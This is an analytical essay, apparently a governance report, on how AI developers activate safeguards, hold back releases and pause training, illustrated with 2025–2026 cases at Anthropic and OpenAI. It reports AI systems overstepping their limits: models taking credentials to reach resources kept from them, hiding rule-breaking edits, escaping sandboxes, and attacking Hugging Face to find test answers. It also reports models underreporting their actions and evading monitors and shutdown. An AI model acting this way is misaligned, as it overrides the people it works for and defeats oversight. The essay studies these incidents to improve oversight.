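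Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member's view that releasing the model without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends in *Risky Business* that other developers copy OpenAI's practice of classifying a model as High without definitive evidence. *ChatGPT Agent*, a more critical review, points out that OpenAI did not say whether it had put its High security controls in place, and that the standard is too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim that it had.

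### The dispute over Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its Level 3 security standard eight days before it released Opus 4. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of the policy, dated 14 May, extended the exclusion to any employee who has access to systems that process model weights or can request it for a limited time.

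Anthropic called this a minor revision. Critics replied that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion covered, and that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. A company that no longer has to defend against theft by its own trusted staff may therefore also be easier for outsiders to steal from. The critics also asked why Anthropic would change the standard at that moment unless it could not meet the old one.

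Anthropic argued that an amateur was more likely to get help building a weapon through a universal jailbreak than through stolen model weights. This is a fair defence for the biological threshold. It is weaker for automated AI research, which the same security standard covered, because a rival might badly want the weights. The timing does not prove that Anthropic had failed to meet the older standard, since temporary measures could have been enough. But outsiders could not check, and a company that changes a requirement a week before applying it should expect people to suspect that it could not meet the original.

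The other complaint was about Level 4, which Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define by the time it reached Level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported on the day of the launch that the current policy did not define Level 4. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic added that its policy did define the capability thresholds that would call for Level 4. Obsolete updated the article and also acknowledged that a marked-up document on Anthropic's website discussed the change. But Obsolete maintained that the original promise had included detailed warning-sign tests, which were still missing.

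Both sides were partly right. Anthropic had written down which abilities would require Level 4 protections, and its tests found Opus 4 well short of them. But it had not finished describing the protections themselves. This gap did little harm in May 2025 because Opus 4 was so far from needing them. It would have been serious for a model close to the Level 4 threshold, because Anthropic would have had no complete set of protections to turn on as a precaution.

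### How precautionary activation fails

The most basic failure is that the safeguards are not ready when they are needed. If Sonnet 3.7 had produced the results that Opus 4 did, Anthropic would have had to improvise, delay the launch or release the model with weaker protection. Security is especially hard to speed up because a company can't change how hundreds of people handle the weights as quickly as it can retrain a filter, which takes an hour or so.

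A company can also come to treat turning on the safeguards as permission to continue. Once they are on, it has less reason to fund the slow studies that would establish how dangerous the model is. OpenAI used almost the same words again when it treated gpt-5-thinking as High, still without definitive evidence. Anthropic later released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the protections of Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", its newer label for this kind of chemical and biological risk. Each decision was cautious on its own, but "treat it as dangerous" could become a routine label while the models keep improving, until safeguards designed for a model that might help a novice are applied to one that could help an expert. To prevent this, a company has to rule out that the model has reached the next threshold each time it activates the safeguards for the current one, as Anthropic did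 for Opus 4.

Removing the precautions raises a different problem. Anthropic said that it might remove or adjust the Level 3 protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold, but its announcement gave no date or test for reaching that conclusion. In practice the question tends to be dropped, because a stronger model arrives before the study of the old one ends. The protections then stay on by default, and researchers are still hindered by a precaution that nobody has shown to be necessary. The burden can also grow, as it did when Anthropic set the filters for its later model Claude Fable 5 to block a wider range of borderline requests, accepting more false positives for greater assurance.

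Removing safeguards too early would be the worse mistake. Without an agreed test, a company that is losing customers over refusals could switch off its filters after one reassuring result. To remove a safeguard, it should need evidence just as strong as it would have needed to launch without one.

### What has to be ready beforehand

Both companies could act quickly in 2025 because they had started early. Anthropic ran a bug bounty to test its new filters on Sonnet 3.7, a model that did not need them. OpenAI similarly used o3 to improve its filters and fix problems in how its staff reviewed flagged conversations. Trying safeguards on a weaker model reveals false alarms and slow procedures while a failure would do little harm.

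An early warning has to leave enough time to prepare protections. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the early-warning line for cyberattacks and might reach the full threshold within months, so the company had sped up work on its protections. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends building a margin of safety into every threshold because the measurements are very uncertain. It also recommends that governments, academics and civil society help set the thresholds, since companies would otherwise decide alone how much risk everyone else must accept.

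The company in the opening example should start with the security work because it takes longest. Before its model approaches the threshold, the company should also have tested its filters by attacking them, measured how fast it can repair them, and arranged exemptions for legitimate biologists. It should write down which test results will trigger activation, who will check that the safeguards work, and what evidence would justify removing them. To be prepared for precautionary activation, it must also decide in advance what to do if the filters fail under attack in the week before launch, and have an option other than launching anyway.

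## Holding back or withdrawing a release

If a company's filters fail in the week before launch, it has options besides releasing the model to everyone or shelving it. It can offer the model only to selected users, block particular abilities, delay the launch, or withdraw the model after launching it.

| Option | Danger it reduces | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Selected users only | Misuse by the general public | Misuse by a vetted user, or by someone who takes over a vetted user's account |
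| Blocking particular abilities | Misuse in the blocked areas | Jailbreaks, and misuse in areas that nobody thought to block |
| Delay | All misuse by customers, while the delay lasts | The same misuse after launch, unless the company improves its safeguards in the meantime |
| Withdrawal | Further misuse by customers | Whatever users have already learned or built with the model |

None of these options stops someone from stealing the weights, and none limits what the model does inside the company.

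A company can release a model to the public with safety classifiers and restrict access to a version without them. Anthropic began doing this in June 2026. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, described Claude Mythos 5 as the same model as Claude Fable 5 but without the safety classifiers, and available only to a small group of customers. The public loses little for ordinary work. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for the public version of the company's November model and 75.3% for the restricted one.

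Vetting users helps a great deal if the worry is that criminals will use the model. It helps much less if the model tends to exceed its instructions, because an honest user can then cause harm by accident.

### Why a company cannot withdraw published weights

A hosted model runs on computers that the company or its cloud partners control. Customers send requests and receive answers, but never hold the weights. The company can cut off one customer, change a filter or switch the model off for everyone. In June 2026 Anthropic made Mythos 5 unavailable under a US government order and later restored it for some American organisations.

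If the company publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. Their requests never reach the company, so it cannot see or block them. They can leave out the filters, which are separate programs, and remove the model's own refusals with further training. Deleting the original file does not affect the copies. The company can revoke the licence, but that will not deter someone planning a biological attack.

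Suppose the company in the opening example learns of a universal jailbreak a month after launch. If it hosts the model, it can retrain its filters the same day or suspend the model in the meantime, but if it has published the weights, it cannot fix or recall the copies already in circulation. Publishing weights should therefore require much stronger evidence than a hosted release. That evidence has to cover attackers with better tools than today's, for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

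Delaying the publication of a model's weights holds back researchers who need them for experiments and organisations that cannot send their data to an outside company. This setback ends when the company publishes the weights, whereas the harm from publishing them too early could continue indefinitely.

### Claude Mythos, February to June 2026

Anthropic saw during training that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In testing, it also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other leading model had done. The simulated network had weak security and no active defenders, and the model failed in a separate simulation of an industrial control system.

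On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Instead, it offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only, under its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and promises up to $100 million in usage credits.

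Anthropic said its decision to hold back the model did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it judged that the catastrophic risks the policy covers remained low. A less cautious company could have followed the same policy and launched the model.

The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's April announcement, in which the company said that before releasing the model more widely, it needed to make progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards on a less risky Claude Opus model. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the necessary safeguards.

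A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It blocked high-risk requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and passed most of them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that the company said it had extensively attacked the new classifiers before launch. The work was presumably well advanced by 2 June. But Anthropic had not published a test that the safeguards needed to pass, so outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had met the condition or the company had relaxed it.

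The hold lasted nine weeks from the April announcement, or fifteen from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using an early version widely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the longer count in an October reply to a critic, reprinted in full in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" and that releasing the model would have made much more economic sense. The longer count probably overstates the delay, because Anthropic changed the model's training several times after February and would have needed some of those weeks before any launch.

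In return, defenders got a head start. By early June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and Amodei argued that many companies had secured their systems before such models became widely available. But Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and patching the flaws had become the bottleneck.

Sceptics doubt that the hold was necessary. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* relays their point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and launched without causing a catastrophe. Anthropic may have exaggerated the danger. But the benchmarks may miss what made Mythos dangerous, or defenders may have fixed some of the worst flaws before GPT-5.5 launched, so the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence either way.

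The restriction may also have been breached. Tech Trenches writes that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Each new partner adds accounts that an intruder could take over, which is a good reason for Anthropic's rule that new partners must meet its security requirements before they get access.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because of the model's own behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and its authorisation. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the model also fell short in how it told users about its work.

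Jain described a trade-off between models that give up at the first obstacle and models that never give up, which may get around obstacles that someone put there on purpose. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than earlier models. A user might ask such an agent to finish a report, and it might use a colleague's password to open a locked file and leave this out of its summary. The omission makes the fault worse because the user can't correct what they don't know about.

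Delaying the release for more training made better sense than limiting the model to vetted users, which would have done little about this problem because the users were not the source of the danger.

OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. Beaumont notes in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the announcement came a day before both a planned meeting between AI executives and President Trump and OpenAI's annual developer conference. Withholding a flagship model just before the conference has an obvious commercial cost, though OpenAI put no figure on it. Holding it back could also have helped the company politically that week. Neither report gives a new release date or a test the model would have to pass.

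Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that a retrained model could pass the tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed and still misbehave elsewhere. Barez wanted evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests, and independent oversight of release decisions. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, also supported the hold but noted that the public could not tell how likely this model was to cause harm. Baronchelli also warned that tests of a single agent may not predict how a group of agents will behave, and companies increasingly use agents in groups.

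### Anthropic's hold of November 2026

The third case comes closest to the problem of unproven safeguards. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The stated reason was that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that Anthropic believes more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

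This release hold is separate from Anthropic's six-week delay, which applies to pretraining of the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Johnson's article treats the two as a single decision. Anthropic gave no end date for the hold, and did not name the models affected or publish the standard the classifiers have to meet.

The hold also did not affect existing products. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Scripps News reported that the company had kept releasing new models in recent months. This is consistent with the stated reason for the hold, since filters that are good enough for one model may be too weak for its successor. But it makes the hold almost impossible for outsiders to verify, because they would have to know what Anthropic had planned to launch and when.

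Amodei called the delays to commercial release and internal use "costly" but gave no amount. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the hold. Tech Trenches points out that an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close that day, which forces some funds to buy.

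Announcing a hold is still better than quietly releasing a model with weak filters. Anthropic could make the next announcement much more informative by stating what share of attacks the classifiers have to stop and how skilled the attackers in the test must be.

### The danger that stays inside the company

Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely while the public had no access to it, and the early versions they used behaved worst. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop one test, and it shut down every other user's similar tests despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. Several times it searched a computer's memory for passwords and other credentials and used them to reach resources that Anthropic had deliberately kept from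 it.

In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it. One version found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, and kept its edits out of the change history.

Anthropic concluded that the model was taking reckless shortcuts to finish its tasks and had no hidden goal. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, and the company saw no equally severe misbehaviour in the final version. But it admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it began using them. Holding back the release could not have prevented these incidents, and it may add to the danger if managers become less careful because no customer has the model.

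Holding back a release may also increase the incentive to steal the model, since nobody can buy it. A hold doesn't slow the company's research, because staff can still use the model to build a stronger one. The gap between what the company has and what the public knows about can therefore widen throughout the hold.

### What rules for internal deployment should add

Some rules already exist, such as OpenAI's rules for models with High cybersecurity ability. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review for Mythos Preview, during which only a small group could use the model. Staff ran about a dozen sets of tests, including one that replayed a week of real requests from the company's programmers. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, but it refused.

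The review found no reason to stop, but it missed the worst behaviour, which appeared only in later use. Anthropic gave several explanations for missing it. The serious failures were rare and tended to occur in long working sessions, which the tests imitated poorly. In one day, the testers could look only for blatant problems, and a small group can't reproduce the variety of work done across a whole company.

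A longer review would help with the first two problems but not the third. To address the third, a company should expand access in steps, starting with a few teams and narrow permissions, and examine the results of each step before taking the next. Anthropic did something similar later in 2026, when it limited internal use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

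Rules should also require controls that act before harm occurs. Much of Anthropic's evidence on Mythos Preview came from automated monitoring that reviewed sessions afterwards. The company found that the model had very occasionally put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open, and only then added measures to prevent it. Reviewing records helps developers learn about a new model, but it can't undo a leak. The model should not have access to credentials it doesn't need, and risky actions should require a person's approval.

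Using a model to build its successor deserves a separate decision. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to make future models more capable, while Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. Safety and security work can start as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety research and capability research, and that nobody outside the company is known to check the 14-day wait. Another weakness is that the wait ends on a fixed date whatever the tests have shown. The rule would be stronger if the company also had to show that the model had behaved acceptably during the wait.

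Finally, outsiders need to know that a powerful model is in use. Anthropic published a Risk Report on 24 February, the same day it opened Mythos to its staff. The forum user joanv, in *joanv's shortform*, asked whether the report should have mentioned the model, but allowed that the model's risks may not yet have been clear. Anthropic published its account of the internal incidents six weeks later. Critics also complain that the framework Anthropic wrote alongside its scaling policy has no binding rules on internal deployment, an omission Amodei defends as necessary flexibility. A duty to notify a regulator or outside evaluator within days of wide internal use would leave room for that flexibility. The evaluator would need real access, though, and thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that AI companies have not fully delivered the employee-like access they promised.

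### Who loses access and who gains

Holding back a model that can find security flaws also withholds it from people who would use it to fix them. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity abilities. After the expansion announced that month, about 200 organisations were due to have access, or roughly one in a thousand of those who would need it. The first partners included few power, water and healthcare organisations, so many in those sectors had to wait two months longer than Apple or Microsoft.

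The chosen organisations gained a commercial advantage as well as safety. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the launch partners, sell security products and could work with a model that smaller competitors could not buy. Anthropic chose the partners itself, so a company it left out had no independent body to appeal to.

There is a good argument for starting with large suppliers. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including hospitals that never had access to the model. Anthropic estimated that for most of its new partners, a major attack on the partner could affect more than 100 million people. Willison, who was not a trusted partner, thought giving the trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. The argument is weaker for a small firm with its own custom software, because no partner will check its code.

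Blocking abilities for everyone else has similar drawbacks. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, admitted in October that biologists joke about how restrictive Claude's filters are and that competitors advertise looser ones. By November, Anthropic was letting security teams and life scientists apply for fuller access through verification programmes. Open applications are fairer than invitations, particularly if the company publishes its criteria and answers quickly.

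Once attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere, keeping a model from defenders does more harm than good. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. A release hold therefore needs a date for reviewing who has access, as well as conditions for ending it.

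## Stopping training and deciding when to restart

The incidents that led OpenAI to halt training in 2026 all began inside the company, where pausing release has no effect. A model there can cause harm without a malicious user, because its developers give it tools, computing power and a goal.

### Which work to stop

Pretraining is the least dangerous activity while it is running, because the model only predicts text and takes no actions. The danger comes mostly from the resulting weights, which are worth stealing and give the model abilities that nobody has tested. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, often as thousands of separate copies, or agents, that run code and use other software. If an agent gets a high score by breaking a rule, training can make the model more likely to break it again.

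Testing a model can be riskier than using the finished product. To find out whether a model can hack, testers ask it to attack something, and they leave out some of the usual safeguards so that refusals don't hide its ability. Using the model in research creates a different danger, because it may pass on its faults when it writes code or training data for its successor.

| What the company stops | Main danger at that stage | Work that can usually continue |
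|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | More capable weights to steal or misuse | Small runs that try out new data and methods |
| Reinforcement learning | Harmful actions, which training may reward | Short runs in stricter isolation |
| Tests with tools | Attacks that spread beyond the test | Tests without tools, and attacks on the test environment by a separate team |
| Use in research | Faults that spread to company systems or the next model | Safety and security work with narrow permissions |

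A company that stopped everything would have trouble restarting, because much of the evidence that a model is safe to train comes from running it. OpenAI therefore kept small training runs going during its August halt and moved safety and alignment work into its more secure environments before other research.

Small diagnostic runs can also make a model look safer than it is. The worst behaviour in OpenAI's July incident came from agents that used a very large amount of computing power for reasoning, and some of it had become more common as training went on. A short run with little computing power might have shown neither the behaviour nor the increase. A company should therefore enlarge its diagnostic runs in steps and check whether bad behaviour increases as they get larger.

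### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's first halt followed an attack by its own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, while the company was training research models it did not intend to release. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and offline. Some found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, which an OpenAI team noticed in late May.

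The leaders who later had to respond did not know about the messages. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team closed one known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, the day the team finished the rebuild, according to OpenAI's timeline.

Over the next few days, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to a hacking test. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that thousands of agents escaped their sandbox and hundreds took part in the attack. They obtained a limited amount of private data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover the activity, and the company disclosed its role two days later.

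The test encouraged the agents to look elsewhere. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the attack. Agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it seemed impossible, and some tried riskier and riskier methods.

OpenAI had given its least restricted models less protection than its products. It already had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It later found that its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software used in customers' versions could reduce the model's tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold.

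### The August halt and the Critical finding

After discovering the attack, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in research whenever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Kahn dates the start of that pause to late July, although OpenAI announced it only on 18 August. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company shifted resources towards safety.

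A second reason for caution appeared during this period. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

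OpenAI slowed Astra's development before it had established that the model had reached the Critical level, at which the halt clause in its Preparedness Framework applies. This was precautionary activation applied to training, but it did not stop development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that development would go slower until the right safeguards were in place. On 18 August, some Astra training was running under the new requirements, while a significant amount of other work was still waiting to move to safer environments.

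Under the new rules, monitors page the safety, security and research teams when they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The teams should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches, which is a substantial permanent burden but a small one compared with another halt.

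#### How OpenAI settled the question

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the company worried that some of the answers might have been in its training data. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra did far better on it than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and built working attacks from them.

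Astra's safeguards therefore had to protect against both malicious users and the model itself. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving about one in twelve for the other filters to catch. OpenAI also gave both models very hard or impossible hacking tasks alongside security systems they could attack as a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests that imitated the original conditions, and Astra never did.

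These results are encouraging, but OpenAI modelled the second test on the July incident, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of shortcut and still take another. The company also limited the release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features.

On the same day, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The company therefore never publicly accepted that it had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, which is when its halt clause would most clearly apply. Four days earlier, it had restarted its large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra. On 18 August it had said that it wanted "more evidence of alignment" before going ahead. It later explained that the new safety and security requirements were in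 place, but it had never said how much evidence would be enough.

### The September halt

On 20 September, 23 days after that restart, another OpenAI model got out of its training environment. The model had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only stored web pages. When its searches failed, it reached a public chatbot on the live internet. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) reports that the model sent at least 20 queries, including one for the capital of France.

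The slow response was more worrying than the queries, which were fairly harmless. Monitors flagged the activity after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alert, as Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports. OpenAI's August rule gave staff 30 minutes to clear the most serious alarms or pause the activity.

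Mediafax reports that OpenAI found other cases of agents reaching outside services, and that its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of them. Some alerts recorded that an agent had failed to get out because it had failed to get the information it was looking for. A 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts offers little protection if the system gives a real escape a lower rating.

OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and inference (running a trained model) in which its most capable models used tools. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident exposed a gap in the network restrictions behind the first assumption.

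This is a good way to decide how much training to stop. Other runs relied on similar network restrictions, so the evidence for their safety had also weakened, even though their agents had not escaped. If OpenAI had halted only the run that failed, it would have treated the incident as a fault in one model.

The scope of the halt was less clear. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for recursive self-improvement, wrote that "all inference" for the most capable models had stopped, while the incident report said the halt covered only work with tools, "defined broadly". Exame noted that OpenAI had not named the other models or said how long the halt was expected to last. OpenAI could reasonably leave the length open, but without a list of models, nobody outside the company could tell whether the halt was complete.

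### What OpenAI did before restarting

Restarting is a separate decision from halting and needs its own evidence. A company can halt because of a suspicion, but time and hard work alone do not resolve it. In September, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming of the whole system before restarting.

The second condition was very important because, if OpenAI had repaired only the gap from 20 September, it would have restarted with other ways out open. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to work on its own defences, and they found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how the company had configured its services. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that these weaknesses let agents leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet.

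OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut down runs. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing the affected run. It decided on the wider halt only after that first pause, so the other runs may have stopped for less time. Three days before restarting, it had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from release, which shows that a company can judge a model unfit for customers but its other training safe to continue.

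According to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune, its red-teaming found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. There could still be a difficult route that the monitors would miss, or an easy one that they would catch. An easy route would be tolerable only if staff could stop a run quickly, and they had just failed to do that. The repaired shutdown system was therefore as important to the restart as the network fixes.

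Some of the evidence also lacked an outside check. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes.

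#### Why OpenAI gave up the affected run

OpenAI did not resume training the model that had escaped. It planned to start a new run with additional alignment measures and tests, even though its reward system had correctly penalised the escape. A narrower response would have been to fix the network and continue from the last saved copy.

There are good reasons to start a new training run. A network repair blocks an action but does not remove the model's tendency to attempt it. OpenAI's investigation of the July incident had found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that fed into the model responsible, and that training then reinforced it. Even if the model was correctly penalized once in September, earlier training could still have left similar habits. A new run also lets developers apply better training from the start and compare the new model with the old one.

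Starting again is more expensive because the company loses the computing power it has already used, and it may not fix the problem, since the same data and rewards could produce the same habits. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* describes how OpenAI had made a different choice with another misaligned internal model, taking it offline for a time while it built new safeguards. A company can reasonably base its decision on whether the fault lies mainly in the environment or in what the model has learned. If it can't tell, it should assume that the model has learned the fault.

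### Anthropic's postponed pretraining

Anthropic stopped at an earlier stage. On 30 November it disclosed that it had moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to meet a higher standard for protecting its weights and aligning the model before pretraining began. Amodei said no incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

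Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes how the company was using the delay. It had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was replacing outside software with its own. Before using major new training methods, it also planned to assess whether they would make models less safe or harder to monitor.

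Postponing a training run is easier than interrupting one. The company has no half-trained weights to protect, and it can use its computers for other work. It can also change the training data, which is much harder to do once the model has learned from it. However, because the model does not exist yet, staff have to prepare for abilities they can only predict.

Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number shows a great deal of effort, but security depends on how many serious flaws are left. One way to estimate that is to have two teams search separately and compare their lists. Suppose the first finds 900 flaws, the second finds 800, and 720 appear on both lists. The second team has found 80% of the first team's flaws, so it has probably found about 80% of all flaws:

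estimated total = (900 × 800) ÷ 720 = 1,000

Together the teams have found 980 flaws, which leaves about 20 to find. If only 400 flaws appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 1,800, and about 500 would remain. The estimate is too low if both teams miss the same difficult flaws, which is likely if both use the same AI model to search. It would still be a better measure of Anthropic's readiness to train than a count of repairs.

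*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that pretraining will wait until "at least" January, so Anthropic can extend the delay. But the company has announced a month for restarting without publishing the tests it must pass first. If the new clusters are unfinished in January, or a red team breaks into them, Anthropic will have to choose between keeping to its schedule and meeting a standard that only insiders can see.

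### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a general pause in AI development but argues that companies need to slow down enough to steer it safely. Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new model that advances the frontier help build its successors. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days when the new model is much more capable.

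A fixed wait slows development most when AI is speeding development up. The table shows this effect, assuming a company can do no work on the next model during the wait.

| Time to develop one generation | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 8% longer | 50% longer |
| 90 days | 16% longer | Twice as long |
| 30 days | 47% longer | Four times as long |

The real effect would be smaller, since staff could continue research with older models. But the pattern explains why Amodei regards the wait as a speed limit. It slows progress fairly little while people do most of the research. If AI systems could produce a new generation every month, a 90-day wait would allow about three generations a year instead of twelve.

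The length of the wait should depend on how quickly staff can notice a problem. In the Hugging Face case, an agent left its first unauthorised message on 12 May, and the alert that exposed the wider activity came on 19 July, 68 days later. A 14-day wait is far shorter than that, while 60 to 90 days is about right. The comparison is loose because that model was still in training and better monitoring would have found the problem much sooner. A company that wants a short wait should first show that its monitors can catch problems like this quickly.

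Staff will also learn more from the 14-day wait if people work with the model, and very little if it sits idle. The safety and security work that Anthropic allows during that time can produce the long, varied sessions in which faults tend to appear. Staff could review those sessions before deciding whether to let the model work on its successor.

### OpenAI's proposal for thresholds

On the day Anthropic disclosed its delay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published an essay whose proposals would require developers to get permission regularly to continue. They proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, which society could raise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*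 quotes their warning that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were "vastly beyond our understanding".

OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

A model that always gives the correct word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower score. Developers can track perplexity during pretraining, before the model has acted, so they could plan to stop at a particular score and check their safeguards there.

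A perplexity score does not show which dangerous abilities a model has or whether anyone can contain it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that scores are also hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its own scores on private code, which outsiders cannot check. The essay also does not specify where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

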